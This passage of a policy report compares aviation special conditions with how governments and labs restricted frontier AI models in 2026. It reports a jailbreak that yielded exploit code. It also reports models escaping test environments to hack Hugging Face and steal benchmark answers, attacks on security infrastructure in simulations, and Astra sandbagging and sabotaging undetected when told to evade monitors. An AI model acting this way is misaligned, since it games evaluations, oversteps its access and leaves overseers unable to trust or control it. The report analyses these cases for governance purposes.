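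If developers had to prove that their models were safe, requiring approval could in practice ban some of them. The regulator would have to refuse the most dangerous models because nobody could demonstrate their safety. Supporters of a ban doubt that any agency would refuse a model when a company had already spent billions of dollars and a foreign rival was close behind. The FAA's record gives them some support. It had the power to refuse or ground an unsafe design, yet it accepted weak evidence for the 787's battery and let the 737 MAX keep flying for more than four months after the first crash.

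## Requirements set for single AI models in 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 the United States had no agency that certified frontier models, but between June and September three models had to meet requirements that others did not. The government suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June and, two weeks later, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In August and September OpenAI set extra requirements for its own GPT-6 Astra. All three cases arose from concern about the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

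### A voluntary testing programme

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he was responding to models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, after consulting other officials, which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

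The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was still building would be covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else, and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut because companies could now take part without delaying a release. He wrote that the framework was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version. This standard is a rough test of novelty, but it compares a model with earlier models, whereas the FAA compares a design feature with the features its rules were written to cover.

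The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement. This is narrower than a ban on any mandatory licensing of AI models, which is how a White House official later described the order. Agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

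At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It protested in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

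Anthropic later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

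Anthropic was in effect arguing for equivalent safety. If weaker models already on the market could do the same things, the jailbreak had not made Fable 5 more dangerous than its competitors. But the tests were Anthropic's own and covered only what Amazon's researchers had reported. The government could reasonably have worried that somebody would extend the technique. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards also matters more than one in Haiku's, because Fable 5 can do more.

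The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. It identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and the department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The article called the order's breadth unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world, and said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected that politics had played a part, because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. If the government had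 published a finding of what was dangerous about the model, like the one the FAA must make for a special condition, outsiders could have judged whether that suspicion was fair.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". In his letter he credited the company with significant progress, but in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) found it unclear what steps had satisfied the government. The Commerce Department ended the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

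The best-documented change is a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to tell whether the government had been waiting for the new classifier.

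Because the government acted after release and with immediate effect, its directive was more like the 2013 grounding of the Boeing 787 than a special condition. But the FAA publicly told airlines what they had to do before they could fly the 787 again. The directive specified what Anthropic had to stop doing, but not what would make the model acceptable again.

Anthropic also made promises about later models. For those that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards. It will report significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common voluntary standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on four questions:

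- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- How easily can somebody find or learn the technique?

If Anthropic's account is correct, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question, because other models could do the same work, and probably low on the second. It might score higher on the third, since the technique seems to have required little more than asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. Such a scale would let the two sides identify which of the four points they disagree about, though it would not settle when a government should suspend a model.

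### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government intervened before the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios the reason was its "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

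OpenAI began a limited preview the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, it said it was acting at the government's request and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House offices cited no law requiring OpenAI to comply and that the company described its participation as voluntary. But the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect harsher treatment if it refused.

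The request also went further than the executive order, under which developers and the government choose early partners together. The administration approved GPT-5.6 customers case by case, using unclear criteria, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Quartz (2026) called the result a government-curated access list.

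OpenAI's own safety rules did not require such a restriction. The company had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, the highest level of cyber danger in those rules. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. On one benchmark, however, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. "Mythos-like" was therefore a plausible description, but the government had not said publicly how close to Mythos a model had to be before restrictions applied.

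CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios described additional tests and meetings but no change to the model or its safeguards. A White House official denied that the administration had given approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies. The denial fits the order's text but is hard to reconcile with the government's approval of the customer list.

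### A licence with unknown requirements

In early June, Dean Ball predicted that the executive order would lead to a licensing system. After the GPT-5.6 request, he argued in his Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done* that events had proved him right. Ball had worked in the Trump White House and contributed to its AI Action Plan. The essay begins with a notice that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, which suggests he had a connection with the company whose release the government was delaying.

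Ball's main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission. He thought even the administration did not know which safeguards would make it comfortable with a model as capable as Mythos. He predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every request for general release. He also doubted they could write a good standard soon, because few had technical experience and the field was changing so quickly that a new standard might be out of date by September.

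He argued that delay has drawbacks. A developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. It also learns how to improve safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use the model, which it cannot do with a hundred selected companies. And if only governments and large companies have the best AI, power becomes more concentrated.

Ball's prediction about refusals was wrong, at least for these two models. The government lifted its restrictions on both within about two weeks, before it had finished the framework. His complaint about unknown requirements was more accurate, because the releases did not show what the government had required. An applicant for an aircraft certificate, by contrast, can read the text of a special condition and design to it. After July 2026, the main lesson a developer with a new model could take from these cases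 was to involve the government early.

Ball agreed that the government's security concerns were legitimate, and there is a good case for acting before a standard exists. Once criminals or foreign spies have used a model to break into a hospital or a power company, withdrawing it does not undo the damage. According to TechSpot, the administration expected a staggered release to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got the model. Restricting a model that proves harmless for two weeks costs its developer some revenue, but releasing a dangerous one too soon could do much more damage. OpenAI later found some evidence for caution about GPT-5.6. In simulated tests, the model sometimes had a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the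 tests.

Urgency justifies a temporary restriction more easily than it justifies secrecy. The government could have published its legal authority, the kind of harm it feared and the conditions for lifting the restriction without revealing the details of a jailbreak. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the Fable 5 order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that became inconvenient, TechCentral reported. Neither the executive order's framework nor an industry standards body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed in July would remove that power.

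### The framework stays hidden

The 60-day deadline for the framework was 1 August. Two days later, an official told CBS News that it was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still not public in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

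Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to pass them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help attackers. Neither reason applies to the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected in October that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that the order gives no criteria for trusted partners. It proposed that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that the government publish the criteria for partners. These centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from AI developers.

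### GPT-6 Astra: the developer's own requirements

OpenAI had published rules for a model like Astra before it had one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model can reach the Critical cyber threshold in either of two ways:

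- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when somebody gives it only a general goal.

The framework described the danger precisely, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revised version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do when a model reached Critical. In aviation terms, the rules contained an objective but no means of compliance.

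OpenAI had to supply the missing details in August. On the 7th it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. It also promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

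The matter had become more urgent that summer, when agents running on other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now required stronger isolation for any program that ran code written by a model, so that one compromised component could not by itself open a path to the internet.

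OpenAI also described its monitoring system, in which automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. These examine what the model has done and the written reasoning behind it, and alert staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI required the system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and whenever Astra used tools.

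On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way for an ordinary user of a protected operating system to gain complete control. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later, initially limiting its advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

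One of those safeguards was training the model to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. The improvement is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent and each had an 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 41 per cent chance per attempt, it would be more than 99 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would still have to get past the classifiers and the monitoring of suspicious accounts. The calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone.

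### Who checked Astra

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside testers helped look for jailbreaks, but OpenAI decided which threshold applied, what the safeguards had to achieve and whether they were good enough, which is more than aviation regulators delegate to manufacturers.

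OpenAI did publish some unfavourable results in *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. Monitoring was one of the main requirements OpenAI had added in August. OpenAI answered that these were adversarial tests and that Astra was less likely overall to break security rules. In simulated attack tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never tried. That is encouraging, but a model that can hide its intentions from a monitor may also be harder to judge by its behaviour in a test. An independent authority might have accepted OpenAI's answer or asked for a safeguard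 that did not depend on reading the model's reasoning, but OpenAI did not have to persuade one.

### OpenAI holds back training of later models

OpenAI also applied stricter conditions to future versions of Astra. It held back some of their larger training runs while it raised the safety and security standards of the environments for those runs. On 28 August, with the new requirements in place, it restarted a large run it had paused. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

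OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had caused great cost and delay to its research. Accepting such delays in a competitive market is better evidence that a company takes its requirements seriously than a statement of principle is. But OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. If a competitor released a stronger model, OpenAI could lower the standard without anyone else's approval.

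### Measured against a special condition

The table compares the three releases with the main parts of a special condition. It shows only what became public about the two government cases.

| Part of a special condition | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated novelty | None | "Mythos-like" ability, according to an unnamed source | Ability above a published threshold |
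| Stated gap in the rules | None | Release standards not yet finished | Existing framework too narrow, according to OpenAI |
| Written requirement | Unpublished directive on access, no known standard for safeguards | Release limited to approved partners, no published standard | Controls described in company posts |
| Public comment | None | None | None |
| Agreed test | CAISI tested the safeguards, but no pass mark is known | CAISI tested the model, but no pass mark is known | OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results |
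| Application to later models | Anthropic's promises and a draft scale for jailbreaks | OpenAI asked for a repeatable process | Monitoring rules for models of similar or greater ability |

The requirements for Astra come closest to a special condition in content. OpenAI identified an ability, compared it with a threshold it had published earlier, admitted that its rules needed to go further and described what it had added. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also began to revise its *Preparedness Framework*, much as an aviation authority may turn a repeated special condition into a general rule. Unlike the government's interventions, OpenAI's process had no decision-maker outside the developer.

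Fable 5 is the hardest case to fit into the table because it is not clear that the government objected to anything new. A jailbreak is a failure of a safeguard. The aviation counterpart would be evidence that an approved part does not work as its maker claimed, which the FAA would address with an airworthiness directive rather than a special condition. The government acted on GPT-5.6 before release and because of what the model could do, which is closer to the purpose of a special condition, but it put even less in writing than it did for Fable 5.

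The public had no chance to comment in any of the three cases before the requirements took effect. That is understandable in an emergency, and even the FAA sometimes asks for comments only when it issues the final text. If the Commerce Department had asked for comments when it issued its order of 12 June, other developers and security researchers could have checked Anthropic's claim that many weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

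## What the cases share, and where frontier AI differs

A special condition works well when the authority knows how safe ordinary products have to be, notices that a product is new, can get good evidence about it, has time to act, and learns from what happens in service. The aviation cases went wrong where one of these was missing. The FAA had poor evidence about the 787's battery and did not recognise that MCAS was new, and air taxis had no baseline rules. Frontier AI has difficulties on all five points, some more serious than others.

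### Equivalent to what?

A special condition must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. For AI, the closest equivalent to such rules is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter is a voluntary guide for developers of the most capable models, who have extra duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Act relatively vague about how developers should carry out these duties. The code describes a process for carrying them out, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

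Under the code, the developer must identify and analyse a model's risks before release and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It reports the results to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, using broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights, and run open-ended tests for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". A new way of manipulating financial markets is not one of the four, but economic security is among the other subjects to consider. The code can therefore cover a danger that nobody has listed, which reduces the need for special conditions.

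The weakness is that the developer decides what is acceptable. It must set and justify its own criteria, normally a series of measurable capability levels, at least two weeks before release. It must add a safety margin and may proceed only if the model passes. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but in terms that can be as general as "moderate" or "critical".

The National Academies' *Role of the Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, part of a 1998 study of the FAA, describes American rules that leave designers largely free to use new materials and structures, provided they show that the result meets the FAA's reliability requirements. The FAA decides how safe the aircraft must be and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The European AI code does nearly the opposite, regulating the process in detail and leaving the level of safety to the company.

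The code contains a kind of equivalence test. A developer can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur than with the reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially raise the risk. No other known difference between the models may materially raise the risk.

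This comparison cannot replace a baseline. A model on the market before the code appeared can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, even if nobody ever fully assessed it. A model with an unprecedented ability will score higher than any reference, so the test is conclusive only for models that don't need a special condition.

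Another exemption sets an even less stable standard. A developer need not follow the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. Guarding such a model may have little value, but the standard drops each time somebody releases a stronger open model, whereas the strength required of an airliner's wing does not depend on what competitors sell.

Supporters of the aviation approach can reply that aviation's baseline was partly arbitrary too. The one-in-a-billion limit rests partly on a guess, and the FAA had no exact precedent for Joby's air taxi. The AI Office could compare companies' own criteria and make the strictest workable version binding, which would give later special conditions a baseline to match. But the officials who set the aviation limit started from a long accident record, and AI regulators have none for the harms they fear most, so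 their first baseline would be much more of a political choice.

### The European code in force

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from developers, access their models and require corrective measures. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The power to require corrective measures is Europe's closest equivalent to a special condition for AI, because the Commission could use it to impose a requirement on a single model.

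The unit responsible had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the code had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release.

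It was harder to say whether the Act covered the attacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had carried out on other organisations during tests. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), says experts therefore doubted that the Act covered these incidents. A Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

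On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that her staff still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

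cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that Commissioner Virkkunen said a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. OpenAI did both with GPT-6 Astra. The code allows such a release if the company judges that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Virkkunen's remark suggests a stricter standard, which nobody has written down.

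### An ability that nobody designed

Boeing's engineers chose the 787's batteries and designed MCAS, whereas an AI developer does not choose every ability a model gains in training and may discover some only after release.

A developer can miss what its own model has done. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations, Hardwareluxx reported. A law requiring Anthropic to disclose everything it knew would not have revealed these incidents before the review.

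This is a serious objection to any procedure that starts when somebody notices a novel feature. EASA's hazard trigger and the American disclosure law don't require novelty. Dropping that requirement would help a little, but the regulator would still learn only what the developer had discovered.

It is more useful to prepare for an ability before it appears. Under the European Commission's code, developers test a model at set points during development and estimate when they will have one that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached. They also describe how their models may change over the next six months. A regulator could use these forecasts to draft a condition early. The developer must update its report if the model's abilities change materially through further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs, or if a similar model has a serious incident.

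Forecasts work best for abilities that people are already looking for. The code listed cyberattacks in 2025, and OpenAI had published a threshold for them, but it still had to pause some work at short notice when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold. An ability on nobody's list would probably take longer to recognise. The experts who led the drafting of the code warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and asked for a unit to do so.

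### What tests of a model can show

The code requires evaluations to be accurate and reproducible, and their results to be a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Developers can show that the results are a fair guide by documenting how the test conditions differ from real use. Boeing lacked this kind of analysis when it relied on industrial battery cells. Testers must also work as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a criminal would. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

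Events in 2026 showed how difficult these standards are to meet. The July test used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's systems for the solutions. A score obtained with stolen answers would be poor evidence of the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, and the break-in was better evidence of what the models could do. In Anthropic's three cases, the testers believed the environment was isolated, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet.

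Scoring involves choices too. When Astra refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, its score is 70 per cent if refusals count as successes, 40 per cent if they count as failures, and 57 per cent if the testers leave them out. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, considers OpenAI's choice defensible but objects that nothing marked it as a judgement rather than a technical step. She proposes a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that regulators can compare them. For a single model, an issue paper could record what the developer wanted to count, whether the regulator agreed, and why.

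A model may also recognise a test. The code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately does badly. OpenAI's models evidently treated their task as a test when they went looking for the answers, and Astra could underperform unnoticed when testers told it to evade monitoring. Both cases make it less reassuring when a test finds no dangerous ability, though neither shows that a model has decided by itself to hide one.

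The effect on test statistics can be large. The 3/n bound for n trials without a failure assumes that every trial is informative. If a model recognises a fraction r of the tests and behaves well in those, only the remaining trials provide evidence:

failure rate in real use < 3 ÷ (n × (1 − r))

| Share of tests the model recognises | Failure rate ruled out by 3,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
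| 50 per cent | 1 in 500 |
| 90 per cent | 1 in 100 |
| 99 per cent | 1 in 10 |

The developer would struggle to estimate r, because a model that conceals its behaviour may also conceal that it has recognised a test. Battery tests do not have this problem, since being observed does not improve a battery's behaviour.

Evaluations are still valuable because they can prove that a model has an ability. Astra's successful attack on a browser was enough, without statistics, to show that it could carry one out. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence, since a better prompt or a new tool might have changed the result. Tests are therefore better at showing that a model needs a special condition than that it meets one.

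Better access would narrow the gap. The code calls for independent evaluators and, where appropriate, for access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to its written reasoning. Developers don't have to use outside evaluators if they search for qualified ones and find none. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, then committed to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. An aviation authority does not depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for access.

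### Years against weeks

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September. The table measures the aviation cases against that interval.

| Aviation case | Time taken | Number of eight-week intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 787: grounding to first flight with the new battery | About 100 days | Almost 2 |
| EASA's air taxi condition: draft to final text | Almost 9 months | Almost 5 |
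| FAA's criteria for Joby: proposal to final text | 16 months | Almost 9 |
| Joby: application to November 2026, still uncertified | 8 years | 52 |
| FAA's general rule on network security, unfinished in July 2026 | About 12 years | More than 70 |

A regulator working at the Joby project's speed would finish its requirements after the model was obsolete. Even EASA's three-week minimum consultation and the code's 20 business days of testing would together take seven of the eight weeks, leaving one week to write the text and settle any disagreement.

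But a special condition can be written quickly. The FAA's repeated conditions on network security took an average of 170 staff hours each, or a little more than four weeks for one person, because the agency already had a text. An AI regulator could reuse a condition on cyberattacks for each model that reached the same level, although the first condition for a new kind of danger would take longest. In an emergency, the regulator could publish a condition first and invite comments afterwards, as the FAA has done.

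The eight weeks also result from developers' choices. A manufacturer must wait for the FAA to certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training to improve security, so waiting is technically possible. A legal duty to wait would be a disadvantage if competitors abroad had no such duty, and it would also keep new defensive tools from people who need them. The objection about time is therefore mostly about how much delay a government is willing to impose.

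The general rules would also need regular updates. The code's lead drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Thirteen of these eight-week intervals fit in two years, so a regulator would probably need temporary requirements for individual models between reviews.

### Downer and the value of accidents

John Downer, who studies technology and society, raises a more fundamental objection in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that people have misunderstood why airliners are so reliable and greatly overestimate how easily aviation's practices transfer to other technologies.

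Downer's argument begins with the limits of tests and models. A test never reproduces service exactly, and an engineer can't be sure which differences matter, so even the most rigorous assessment can leave errors undetected. This may be tolerable for ordinary reliability, but he argues that it should prevent engineers from establishing the near-perfect reliability that society demands of its most dangerous technologies. Airliners seem to have achieved it anyway, so something other than testing must explain their record.

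Part of his explanation is that the design has changed so little. Manufacturers have built essentially the same jetliner for 70 years, according to a review of the book quoted in *How to De-Bollocks Cryptography?* (Chkoreff, 2024), a post to a cryptography mailing list. Accidents reveal mistakes that the tests missed, and engineers can apply the lessons to the next aircraft because it is so similar. If this is right, an AI regulator that copied the FAA's tests and paperwork would copy the less important part of the system.

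The battery and MCAS both fit this account. Each departed from earlier designs and passed certification based on a wrong assumption, and the mistake came to light within about a year and a half of the aircraft entering service. The FAA's priorities also give Downer some support. In 1998 the agency's certification service ranked the safety of aircraft already in service first, rulemaking second and new certificates third, according to the National Academies.

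Fly-by-wire controls are a partial counterexample, because manufacturers introduced them widely even though they changed how pilots fly. But the A320 kept the familiar shape of an airliner, and the FAA revised its special conditions as experience accumulated, so the case also illustrates gradual learning. A stable design also doesn't protect an aircraft from every failure. In January 2024, a door plug broke away from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, treated it as an ominous anomaly because a simple, preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance caused it.

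The best counterargument in AI's favor is that models accumulate service experience much faster than aircraft. The 787 fleet took more than a year to fly about 52,000 hours. A model used by a million people for an hour a day each would reach that total in about 75 minutes. Successive models may also share enough of their design and training for lessons from one to apply to the next. For common and visible faults, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, developers could therefore learn faster than the aviation industry ever has.

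Learning from use helps less with rare or hidden harms. A billion harmless conversations are little evidence of what happens when a skilled criminal gets past the safeguards, and a successful attacker has no reason to report it. Learning also depends on people finding out what happened. A regulator hears about an airliner crash whether or not the manufacturer reports it. Under the code, AI developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, but Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

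Some harms also cannot be undone. The code lists irreversibility among the features that can make a risk systemic, along with harm that spreads faster than people can respond. Regulators would learn from an engineered epidemic or the theft of a very dangerous model, but too late for the people affected. They therefore cannot rely on accidents to correct their mistakes about such harms, and if Downer is right, they cannot rely on tests to show that the probability of these harms is close to zero either.

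A developer can limit the damage from a wrong assessment by first giving a model to a small group, keeping it away from networks and critical systems, and studying near misses before extending access. The 787's steel battery enclosure similarly limits the damage if a battery fails. Containment can also fail, as it did when models that were supposed to be confined to a test environment attacked Hugging Face. If one failure could cause irreversible harm on a large scale and nobody can show that the containment will hold, the regulator should refuse permission. A special condition would not be enough, because the regulator could not correct it before the harm was done.

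### A special condition for a cyber capability

The draft below is an illustration written for this report, and it follows the FAA's order for special conditions. The company, model and authority are fictional. Example Labs wants to release Model X. During training, testers find that the model can discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into a complete attack without human help.

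| Field | Draft entry | Can the authority fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Model X, with its weights, safeguards and permitted tools | Yes, but a new tool or further training may create a different product |
| Certification basis | General rules for frontier models | No, unless a legislature or regulator has adopted some |
| Novel feature | Finds unknown flaws and builds complete attacks without help | Yes, from test results |
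| Why the rules are inadequate | They name cyberattacks as a risk but set no acceptable level | Yes, if the rules resemble the European code |
| Equivalent level of safety | No entry | No |
| Means of compliance | Outside experts attack the safeguards for at least 20 business days | Partly, because no agreed result counts as a pass |
| Applicability | Model X and later versions with the same ability | Yes |

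The requirements themselves come last:

1. Example Labs must ensure that users without special approval obtain working attacks on unknown flaws no more than ___ times per ___.
2. No single failure of a safeguard, including the model's training to refuse, may allow such a user to obtain one.
3. When Model X runs code in training, testing or service, no single fault may give it unauthorised access to an outside network.
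4. Example Labs must detect an attack that involves Model X and stop it within ___ minutes.
5. Example Labs must protect the weights from a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months, €1 million and no existing access to its systems.
6. Example Labs must report a serious breach within five days of learning that Model X was involved.

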